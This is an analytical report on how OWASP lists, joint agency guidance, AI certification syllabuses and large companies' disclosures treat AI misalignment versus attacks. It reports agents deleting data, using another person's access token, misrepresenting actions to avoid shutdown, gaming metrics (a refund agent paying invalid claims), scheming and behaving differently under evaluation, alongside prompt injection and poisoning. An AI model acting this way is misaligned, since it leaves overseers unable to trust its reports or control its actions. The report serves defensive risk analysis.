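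Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the whole approach. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that a system can repair its own security gaps only if it has enough agency, and that restricting it leaves a company with something "less capable and less secure", in the publication's paraphrase. Maccherone also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time it runs. Maccherone therefore recommends that companies invest in detecting failures quickly and adapting so that they do not recur.

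Faster detection would help, but in a case as quick as the PocketOS deletion, feedback would have arrived after the data was gone. A cap on refunds also doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Letting an agent repair its own controls requires more trust in the model, and the experiments on false labels and covert sabotage give some reason to withhold that trust. Maccherone's objection is stronger against approval steps, which slow useful work and which people may learn to click through.

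The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and adding autonomy gradually, and they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". OWASP is moving from advice towards enforcement. In September 2026, it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation and would use it to extend its guidance to controlling agents while they run (OWASP, 2026).

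### The 2026 list for language model applications

OWASP (2026) published the new edition of the LLM list in August. The last column below shows whether each entry needs an attacker, as with the agentic list.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Either way |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Either way |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Either way |
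| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Either way |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | No |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Yes |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Yes |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Yes |

Prompt injection counts as "either way" because Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it to include legitimate users whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Sensitive information often leaks after users enter it by accident. Unbounded Consumption is runaway use of computing, and either an attacker or an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off hundreds of operations, so limiting the number of requests is no longer enough.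 Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, and a cap on the steps an agent can take.

Most of the entries marked "yes" are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. An outsider might tamper with a component or training data, or extract the hidden instructions and tool descriptions given to a model. OWASP advises builders to assume that outsiders can discover this hidden material, and so to keep secrets out of it. The last two entries are the hardest to classify because careless design could cause either problem without an attacker. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses are faults in the searchable store that supplies documents to a model, and Improper Output Handling means that other software acts on a model's output without checking it.

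Misinformation is the only one of the twenty entries on the two lists that clearly needs no attacker. Its causes include hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer who then spends three hours looking for the flaw. OWASP recommends making the model rely on authoritative, current sources and verify claims before acting on them. This addresses factual errors, but a well-informed model can still pursue the wrong goal. Rogue Agents is the entry that comes closest to covering such a model, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes scheming among its patterns.

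### How votes and incidents produce the ranking

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The community vote makes up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter, according to ReversingLabs and Invicti, which both take the weights from the list document. OWASP confirmed in its September announcement that the project tested the vote against thousands of incidents, but did not give the weights.

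A simple version of the formula, with invented scores from 0 to 10 for both parts, shows how much the vote matters.

Score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident record

A risk that voters rate 10 scores 7.5 even if it has no recorded incidents. A risk that voters rate 2 scores 1.5 with no recorded incidents and 4 with the worst possible incident record. To reach 4 without any incidents, a risk needs a vote of about 5.3, which is more than two and a half times as high.

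Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone, but the vote kept it first. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident record but near the bottom of the vote, and finished seventh. The vote and the record largely agreed on Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure.

The project's leaders give two reasons for weighting votes heavily. They say the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data should not overturn. They also argue that incident counts understate prompt injection in particular, because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, and Wilson says attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. But the count would also be low if the risk were small, so the explanation needs other evidence.

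A similar difficulty affects the risks that alignment researchers study. There would be few incidents whether a model hid its goals successfully or had no hidden goals. Most of the evidence for hidden goals comes from staged experiments, which vulnerability databases do not include. Hidden goals would therefore earn almost nothing in the quarter of the score that depends on incidents, and their rank would depend on whether security practitioners found the experiments convincing. They would still rank higher than in a list based only on incidents, where they would come last.

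Incident records also miss some ordinary failures. When a company regards an agent's deletions as authorised, as in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, it has no software flaw to report to a vulnerability database. The database of AI harms could record such a case only if somebody made it public.

The project's main advice for 2026 applies whatever the order of the entries. Its leaders tell builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Wilson explains that when the list began, practitioners compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that careful programming can largely prevent. They now regard prompt injection as unavoidable.

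### What the security agencies mean by "behaviour"

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance it wrote with the American National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories, including the following four. Privilege risks come from excessive access and stolen identities. Design and configuration risks include unvetted components, out-of-date permissions and poor separation between systems. Structural risks arise from the links between agents, tools and the outside world, and include "rogue agents", which the agencies define as compromised ones. Accountability risks cover opaque decisions, inaccurate answers and logs from which nobody can work out what caused an outcome.

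The remaining category, behaviour, is closer to alignment research than anything in OWASP's LLM list. One of its four parts is goal misalignment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. They call this specification gaming, a term that overlaps heavily with reward hacking. They also include agents that take extreme actions in pursuit of a goal and agents that misunderstand an ambiguous request.

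Another part is deceptive behaviour. An agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. It may also behave differently when it believes it is being evaluated. The agencies suggest this can happen because designers optimise agents to perform well on key tests, so agents learn to adapt to particular situations. On this explanation, evaluation awareness need not involve a hidden goal, which fits the alignment researchers' caution about such signs.

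The other two parts are emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that nobody planned or foresaw, and malicious exploitation, which again covers prompt injection and poisoned data. Malicious exploitation seems out of place, because the other three parts concern what an agent may do without an attacker.

Each category comes with a scenario, and most of the scenarios involve an attacker. In the one for behaviour, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. It has no goal of its own and deceives nobody. The scenarios for privilege and for design and configuration also depend on an attacker. In the structural scenario, a fault leads an agent to pick a tool that may be malicious or only misconfigured. The accountability scenario has no attacker.

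The recommended controls address misalignment. Developers should test for specification gaming, train agents in simulated environments, and vary the timing and conditions of evaluations. Operators should watch for differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. They should also deny agents write access to logs and test whether an agent can evade its safeguards.

A deployer can use only some of this, because a company that builds on another firm's model usually cannot change how that firm trained it and has to rely on the developer for that part. The agencies recommend detecting "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline. This would catch an agent that openly adopted a new objective, but not one that concealed it by reporting the approved one. Comparing an agent's statements with its actions is a better check if the actions are visible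 and somebody recognises them as wrong. The agencies also say that gaps in current testing methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

The agencies nevertheless want organisations to manage AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, because they consider AI systems "fundamentally IT systems". This is practical, since most deployers already have access controls and incident teams but few have anyone who studies deception in models. But it is hard to reconcile with the section on deception, because a deceptive model may behave differently when someone inspects it, unlike a firewall. The agencies partly recognise this when they say that governance designed for people does not always transfer to autonomous agents. Their safest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which avoids the problem and is stricter than OWASP's advice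 to contain the damage.

### Which failures do model makers and cloud companies attribute to the model?

Google, which also trains AI models, adapts OWASP's entry for app developers in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*. The failure begins when a developer grants a model "unnecessary or overly permissive abilities". An attacker can then use prompt injection to make the model misuse them. Google acknowledges that the resulting actions may be unintended, but an attacker is the only cause it names in describing the risk.

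OWASP's broader 2025 text says that excessive agency can cause damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and lists hallucination, badly written prompts and "just a poorly-performing model" alongside attacks. Google's shorter version includes attacks but omits poorly performing models. Both give developers nearly the same instruction, which is to narrow the model's abilities. But a developer who reads only Google's description might conclude that an app with no untrusted inputs has little to worry about, and PocketOS's experience suggests otherwise.

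Akamai, a cloud and security company, says the increased emphasis on agentic systems is one of the most notable changes in the 2026 list. In OWASP's announcement, Wilson responds to the same shift by advising security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". This advice allows for a model that goes wrong without an attacker, but it does not distinguish random errors from a model's persistent attempts to finish its task. The distinction matters because a permission limit that contains random errors may not contain a model that searches for a way around it.

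Other large companies also draw on OWASP's work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures refers to OWASP's earlier work on threats, that NVIDIA's safety and security framework relies heavily on OWASP's threat modelling guide, and that products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft cite or include OWASP material. This shared source gives builders a common vocabulary, but it also means that finding the same risks in several guides is not independent confirmation of them.

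## What do certification courses teach about AI risk?

Certification courses teach AI risk mainly as a matter of law, documentation and defence against attackers. In the public outlines of four certificates for people who govern or secure AI, misalignment appears once, as an example. Alignment courses, by contrast, spend much of their time on misalignment and very little on the duties of a company that uses AI.

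Syllabuses are worth comparing because some examining bodies publish how many questions each topic gets, which indicates how much a practitioner needs to know about it. OWASP's lists rank risks but don't include such a measure.

### The AI Governance Professional certificate

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. According to IAPP, member volunteers helped write the original syllabus, and IBM staff commented on drafts. Brenda Leong, the curriculum's executive editor, argued that AI risks have enough in common with privacy risks that data protection is a sufficient place to start.

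Version 2.1 of the syllabus has applied since February 2026. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* gives the exam 85 scored questions and 15 unscored ones. The scored questions fall into four domains:

| Domain | Scored questions |
|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16 to 20 |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19 to 23 |
| Governing AI development | 21 to 25 |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21 to 25 |

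IAPP splits each domain into competencies, and each competency into indicators, which are particular things a candidate must know or be able to do. One competency in the first domain, worth 4 to 6 questions, covers what AI is and why it needs governance. One of its four indicators requires candidates to identify types of risk and harm, with three examples: "misalignment with objectives", ethics and bias risk, and complexity and scalability. Misalignment appears nowhere else in the syllabus.

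If IAPP spread its questions evenly over the indicators and examples, misalignment would get the following share, taking 5 questions as the middle of the range:

5 ÷ 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.42 questions

0.42 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.5% of the exam

Using 4 or 6 questions instead gives 0.4% or 0.6%. This is only an estimate, since IAPP could write two questions on misalignment or none. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation, and a candidate who divided that time in the same proportion would spend about nine minutes on misalignment. The law gets far more attention. The previous edition of the blueprint, IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), had the same four ranges, and its three competencies on privacy law, other existing law and the European Union's AI Act together accounted for about 16 questions.

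Even the half a percent may be too high, because "objectives" is ambiguous. It could mean what the designers wanted the model to do, which is the alignment researchers' concern, or the company's business objectives. A chatbot that does what its makers intended but doesn't help the company sell anything would be misaligned only in the business sense.

The syllabus is more specific about why AI systems fail. The 2025 edition lists five example causes: brittleness, lack of robustness, poor data, insufficient testing, and drift (changes in a model or its data over time). None of these describes the PocketOS agent very well except insufficient testing, which could be said of almost any failure. The agent was capable enough to find and use a credential, and the problem was what it used the credential for.

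Candidates must also know how to create a policy and controls for deactivating an AI system. IAPP gives regulatory requirements and performance issues as example reasons to deactivate one. The same controls would stop a misaligned agent, so this part of the syllabus is more useful against misalignment than its wording suggests. But somebody has to decide to use them, and a misaligned agent may have excellent performance figures. A manager watching for poor performance would have switched off the honest customer support agent and kept the one that closed tickets without solving anything.

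The 2025 edition lists red teaming as an example of a periodic check, alongside audits, threat modelling and security testing. IAPP includes it for both developers and deployers but does not specify what the red team should look for, so a candidate could pass without learning that the term covers two different exercises.

The 2025 edition lists autonomy among the characteristics that make AI hard to govern but does not mention agents. The changes IAPP announced for 2026 were broader coverage of legislation, more consistent use of the word "system", and extra examples. IAPP notifies candidates of changes at least 90 days before they reach the exam, so it had to settle the 2026 edition by early November 2025, a month before OWASP released its agentic list. The questions also change slowly. IAPP usually replaces 10% to 15% of each version of the exam per year, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual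 Updates*.

The original syllabus may have given more space to safety research than later versions do. Cornelia Kutterer, an IAPP adviser, said it covered "evolving safety research". For version 2, IAPP chose to focus on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions". The 2025 edition still included ARIA, a NIST programme for measuring AI safety, but version 2.1 drops it. ARIA was never specifically about misalignment, so its removal is weak evidence that IAPP has lost interest in misalignment.

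### How do the two standards handle unintended behaviour?

AIGP candidates learn two main standards for managing AI risk, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Neither depends on knowing why a system misbehaved, which helps when an agent's motives are unclear.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organises risk work into four functions. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, mapping means working out how a system will be used and what could go wrong, measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding what to do about them. NIST says the actions in each function are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order.

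Unintended behaviour comes up mostly under "manage". According to NIST's *Manage*, an organisation should determine before launch whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether to go ahead. *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, reproduces two more provisions that apply after launch. The organisation should have procedures for responding to previously unknown risks. It should also be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and somebody should be responsible for doing so.

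NIST's companion Playbook suggests how to carry this out. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), includes the suggestion that organisations prepare protocols, resources and metrics for the decision to switch a system off. The Playbook also cautions, in the copy at myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, that departing from a system's intended use does not always increase risk, and that rigorous testing helps prevent harm whatever the intended use. The point about testing partly answers Khlaaf's worry that people will assume a system is safe because it does what its designers wanted.

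Suppose a refund agent starts paying invalid claims because satisfied customers raise its score. Once staff see the payments, the outcome is plainly inconsistent with the intended use, and the company can sensibly stop the agent before finding the cause. But the provision applies to systems that "demonstrate" a problem. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks somebody is checking would not demonstrate one, and it could pass the check before launch for the same reason.

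Alignment researchers have tried to get NIST to address the problem more directly. In 2024, NIST drafted a profile that applies its framework to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", but put it under "Human-AI Configuration", a category about how people and AI systems interact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) responded that June and asked for a separate misalignment category. It argued that companies have strong economic incentives to build systems that plan further ahead and act more autonomously, which will make them harder to oversee.

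A reader who finds misalignment under human-AI interaction may look for the fault in how staff set up or use a system, and conclude that staff need better instructions and training, although the fault may come from how the developer trained the model. MIRI's own proposal was too broad. *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) defines misalignment risks as arising when a system's objectives, actions or behaviours "do not align with human values, intentions, or expectations", which would include an ordinary bug that makes a program crash unexpectedly. NIST's final profile, published in July 2024, has twelve risk categories, and misalignment is not one of them.

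ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, the policies, roles, risk assessments, audits and reviews it uses to control its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, whereas NIST's framework has no certificate. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity, it must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, and later check that the fix worked. ISO's standards for quality and information security have the same procedure.

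In the refund agent's case, a company following this procedure would block the payments and also ask why the agent made them. It might find that the company's own satisfaction score had encouraged them. The ISO procedure could therefore lead a company to discover reward hacking even if nobody there knew the term. It would be less effective for a tendency that came from the model's original training, which a deployer can't control. The company could complain to the developer, switch models or tighten permissions. An ISO auditor checks whether the organisation has suitable processes and follows them, not whether the model has the right goals.

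### Three certificates for security staff

ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security managers, offers the Advanced in AI Security Management certificate (AAISM) to people who hold either CISM or CISSP, two established security qualifications. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* divides the exam's 90 questions among governance and programme management (31%), risk management (31%), and technologies and controls (38%). It also lists 22 tasks that certificate holders should be able to do, none of which mentions misalignment.

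The nearest task is human oversight of an AI system's inputs and outputs, "including trust and safety, quality, explainability, and robustness". A reviewer doing this well might notice an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Other tasks cover containing and recovering from AI security incidents. These would help after an agent did damage if the company recognised the damage as an incident, which the organisation in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* did not. ISACA does use the word "align", but to mean matching AI management to business objectives.

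CompTIA, an IT industry association, aims its SecAI+ certificate at more technical staff. The exam launched on 17 February 2026 and has up to 60 questions in 60 minutes. The exam outline, CompTIA (2025), gives 40% of the exam to securing AI systems, where candidates must be able to analyse evidence of an attack and suggest controls.

CompTIA's list of attacks has 21 entries, some of which are not attacks. Prompt injection and model theft are, but hallucination, overreliance and excessive agency can happen without an attacker. The list includes all ten risks from OWASP's original 2023 list for language models, and CompTIA seems to have put them under "attacks" without separating the ones that can arise from a badly performing model. A candidate who took the heading literally would start investigating the PocketOS deletion by looking for an intruder. The controls CompTIA recommends, including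 least privilege and access controls, would still have been the right ones.

The SecAI+ outline also lists "autonomous systems" as one of six risks associated with AI, alongside risks such as intellectual property and the unauthorised use of AI by staff, but does not explain the risk. The outline does not mention misalignment, and it uses "alignment" only in the phrase "alignment with corporate objectives". However, CompTIA includes the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has an entry for misalignment, among the resources that candidates should use for threat modelling.

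The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, developed the third certificate, Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE), with Northeastern University. Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* lists ten modules, on subjects such as AI architecture, ethics, compliance, cloud security and privacy. Only the seventh, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety", has safety in its title. Learning Tree's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*, a training company's course page, describes this module as distinguishing safety from security and highlighting "the unique challenges of securing GenAI". So even in the safety module, much of the material is about security. Cloud Security Alliance's *TAISE Curriculum Overview* (2025) names bias and explainability as the key challenges.

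The exam has six questions for each module and a pass mark of 80%, so a candidate needs 48 correct answers out of 60. A candidate could miss all six questions on the safety module, plus six others, and still become a Trusted AI Safety Expert. The exam is also open-book and unsupervised. The training may well be good, but an employer should not assume that someone with the title knows about AI safety in the sense alignment researchers use the term.

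### What an alignment course covers instead

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, runs a free course called *Technical AI Safety*. It takes 30 hours, the minimum study time that IAPP recommends for the AIGP. Its main topics are alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations and red teaming, scalable oversight, and AI control. Control means arranging safeguards so that a model cannot do serious harm even if it is misaligned.

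BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* lists 3 hours 25 minutes for training safer models and 2 hours 40 minutes for minimising harm. The unit on minimising harm, which starts with a session called "Assuming harm", is close to OWASP's advice to build systems that stay safe when the model fails. A participant's summary of the course, *Technical AI Safety* (2025), includes deception and scheming among the key areas of study. It also mentions data poisoning, so the course covers some topics that security people would recognise.

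A reading group run by MAIA, a student organisation at MIT, goes further into the theory. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) devotes a session each to outer alignment, which concerns whether developers have specified the right goal, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model has adopted it. It also covers specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, instrumental convergence and evaluation awareness. The governance session deals with liability law, export controls and the regulation of computing power, so it would give little help to someone deciding whether an agent may read customer records.

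The table compares BlueDot's course with the four certificates on seven topics. "No" means the topic does not appear in the public outline, although an instructor might still teach it.

| Topic | AIGP | AAISM | SecAI+ | TAISE | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | One example | No | No | No | Main subject |
| Deception or scheming | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agents or autonomy | Autonomy (2025 edition) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
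| Attacks on AI systems | Threat modelling and security testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data poisoning |
| Red teaming | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Switching a system off | Yes | Incident containment | No | Incident response | No |
| Law and compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of this difference follows from the courses' purposes. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline", and its graduates go to AI laboratories, fellowships and government institutes. The AIGP prepares people to run governance inside ordinary companies, where nobody will ask them to interpret a model's internal workings. The gap in how the courses cover deception is harder to excuse. A deployer doesn't need to know how to detect a scheming model, but it needs to know that a clean test result may be misleading, and a course could teach that in a few minutes.

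### How much can a syllabus show about practice?

A syllabus shows what a group of experts thinks a professional should know, but not what certificate holders remember or do at work. Even a question on misalignment might require very little of candidates, because IAPP's questions mostly test whether they can remember, understand, apply or analyse the material. One of the three sample questions in its study guide asks what makes an AI system explainable, and the first option is that people can understand it.

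The omissions could also matter less than they appear to, because someone who has learned to monitor a system, limit its permissions and shut it down can contain a misaligned agent without having heard of misalignment. A BlueDot graduate who can explain goal misgeneralisation may not know how to do practical tasks such as revoking an access token.

Few people seem to hold the AI certificates so far. The news site AlgeriaTech, citing IAPP's 2025 AI governance report, puts the number of AIGP holders worldwide at fewer than 4,000, but this figure is second-hand and probably out of date. White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that IAPP has granted more than 100,000 certifications of all kinds, but one person can hold several, and Tobey already had at least four others. ISACA says that more than 48,000 people hold CISM, one of the two qualifications that lead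 to its AI security certificate, but gives no number for the AI certificate itself. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses. These figures are not comparable, since attending a course is different from passing an exam, but they suggest that most companies deploying AI have no staff with any of this training.

ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll offers some evidence about one skill the courses cover. *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners* (Sims) reports that 59% of the professionals polled, who work in audit, security and related fields, did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. ISACA was selling a new certificate at the time, and some respondents may not have known the answer even though a colleague did. The poll also does not show whether certified staff are more likely to know.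 Still, if the figure is roughly right, many organisations have yet to establish the control that IAPP and NIST both recommend.

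## Which AI risks do large companies acknowledge?

The AI risks that large companies mention in public are mostly discrimination, hacking, fraud and privacy. Of the 100 largest listed companies in the world, 41 acknowledge that AI could discriminate against people, and two that it could be misaligned. About a third acknowledge no AI risk at all.

These figures come from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of company documents by some of the researchers behind the MIT risk taxonomy. The documents show what a company is willing to tell investors, customers and regulators, which certification syllabuses do not.

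### How the researchers counted acknowledgements

Saeri's team took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In early 2026 they searched each company's website and retrieved its latest annual report. A language model screened 13,999 search results, and a person decided which documents to keep. The final collection had 539 documents. About 41% were annual reports, and the rest included sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies.

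A keyword search found 7,085 passages in these documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then labelled which of the taxonomy's 24 risks each passage acknowledged, and a person reviewed the labels for every company and every risk. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, not say what it was doing about it. Nvidia, for example, told investors that AI products may "reflect unintended bias", which counted as acknowledging discrimination.

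The researchers also had people code 500 of the passages independently. GPT-5.2 generally agreed with the human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk more than they agreed with one another. Identifying which risk it acknowledged was harder for both the model and the human coders. The researchers measured agreement on the type of risk by dividing the number of labels two coders shared by the number of different labels they used between them. For example, a coder who chose discrimination and fraud would score 0.5 against one who chose only discrimination. GPT-5.2 averaged between 0.51 and 0.76 against the human coders, who averaged between 0.48 and 0.64 against each other.

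The labels are uncertain enough that a gap of two or three companies between risks means little, but coding errors could hardly produce a gap of 41 to 2. The human review started from the model's labels, so it was better at removing wrong labels than at finding acknowledgements the model had missed.

### Discrimination first, misalignment near the bottom

The table gives the five most acknowledged risks and six others that matter for the comparison with alignment research.

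| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% |
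| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

The 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 AI risks each, while the average framework in the MIT repository covers 8. Thirty-two of the companies acknowledged none. The five most often acknowledged risks made up just over half of all acknowledgements, and misalignment made up less than 1%.

Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risk (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Each randomly chosen company represents nine in this estimate, so the figures for rare risks are very rough. The estimate that 0.9% acknowledge competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers neglect safety, is based only on Wolters Kluwer, which sells information and software to professionals. The company wrote that some AI vendors "may be tempted to cut corners".

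Companies also say little about AI security vulnerabilities, the subject of most security lists. Only 15 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged them, although they include prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk for language model applications. A company's public documents are evidently a poor guide to what worries its security team. This general reticence may explain some of the silence about misalignment, but misalignment still gets far less attention than security.

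The category names can mislead. Most of the examples that Saeri's team quotes under "Devaluation of human creativity" are about companies' own intellectual property, although the name suggests concern for artists and writers. Disney, for instance, told investors that it was uncertain whether copyright would protect works made with generative AI. One exception is Itochu, a Japanese trading company, which wrote about performers whose voices AI had copied without permission.

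The most misleading category is "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers AI-written malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The study does not separate ordinary hacking from weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and most of the quoted examples concern hacking. PepsiCo counts because it warned that AI could help attackers create new malware. Google's parent company, Alphabet, counts because its safety framework covers models that could fully automate some cyberattacks. The 35% therefore does not measure how many large companies acknowledge that AI could help someone commit mass murder. None of the 11 largest chemical and pharmaceutical companies acknowledged the category, even though it includes chemical and biological weapons.

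### Two developers out of thirteen

*Unmitigated?* reports that 11 of 13 general-purpose AI developers (85%) acknowledged discrimination and 2 (15%) acknowledged misalignment. These companies might be expected to say more about misalignment, because they train the models.

The 13 are Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Tencent, Alibaba, Samsung, AMD, IBM, Salesforce and China Mobile. The researchers classified only Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba as having general-purpose model development as their main AI role. Because the group is so small, one more company acknowledging misalignment would have raised the share from 15% to 23%. The corresponding estimate for developers among the 1,000 largest companies is too imprecise to be useful, with a confidence interval of 6.5% to 93.5%.

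Only Alphabet and IBM acknowledged misalignment. Alphabet did so in the May 2024 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which leaves the problem for later, saying that protection against AI systems acting against humans "may require additional Framework components". IBM went into more detail in a guide to the risks of agents. The guide lists agents that apply learned goals inappropriately in new situations, which is close to goal misgeneralisation, and agents that use deceptive tactics, including "scheming". It also lists people using agents for unintended purposes, which is misuse rather than misalignment.

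Some of the risks alignment researchers fear fall under "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception, cyberattack and self-replication that could cause mass harm. Four of the 13 developers acknowledged this risk. Alphabet acknowledged both risks, so at most five of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged either.

The study probably understates what developers publish about misalignment. The researchers left out model cards and other documents about individual models, the kind of document in which Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.6 using another person's access token. They also left out advice to other companies on managing AI risks, which excludes much of the vendor literature. And because they sampled companies by market value, they missed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded at the time. Adding Anthropic, which publishes long reports on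 misalignment, would make the count 3 of 14, or 21%.

These exclusions applied to both risks, so they do not explain the difference between them. Eleven of the 13 developers discussed discrimination in documents about the company as a whole. If the others write about misalignment, they mostly do so in technical documents that an investor or a customer's compliance officer is less likely to read.

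### What 272 experts thought of the same risks

To check whether misalignment is a minor risk that companies could reasonably say little about, Saeri's team compared the disclosures with their own earlier survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

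For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe damage to something like privacy or democracy. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 125 of the 272 claimed expertise in misalignment.

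The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment.

| Risk | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm | Chance of catastrophic harm | Acknowledged by 100 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 53.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 51.9% | 12.8% | 16% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 21.0% | 35% |
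| Power centralisation | 49.6% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Misalignment | 39.3% | about 17% | 2% |

Misalignment ranked 14th of 23 risks by the combined chance of severe or catastrophic harm. (The researchers dropped the 24th, the welfare of AI systems, because their scale did not cover harm to AI.) It ranked much higher by the chance of catastrophe alone. The experts put that chance at 9% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, and 8 points higher, or about 17%, if they did not. The 17% is higher than the figure for false information and roughly level with the one for competitive dynamics. So the experts thought misalignment was less likely than false information to do serious harm, but more likely to be catastrophic if it did.

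The experts gave discrimination a 39.4% chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, almost the same as misalignment. Yet 41 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment, so the experts' severity estimates cannot explain the difference.

Across all 23 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe a risk is and how often companies acknowledge it. The rank correlation was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), where 1 would mean that companies acknowledged the most severe risks most often and −1 that they acknowledged them least often. With so few risks, the data are compatible with a weak relationship in either direction, but not with a strong tendency to acknowledge the most severe risks more often.

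The researchers treat weapons and cyberattacks as an exception among severe risks because many companies acknowledge them. This exception is doubtful, since the experts rated a category that includes biological and nuclear weapons, while companies such as PepsiCo wrote about malware. If the study had separated the two, mass-casualty weapons might well have been among the severe risks that companies hardly mention.

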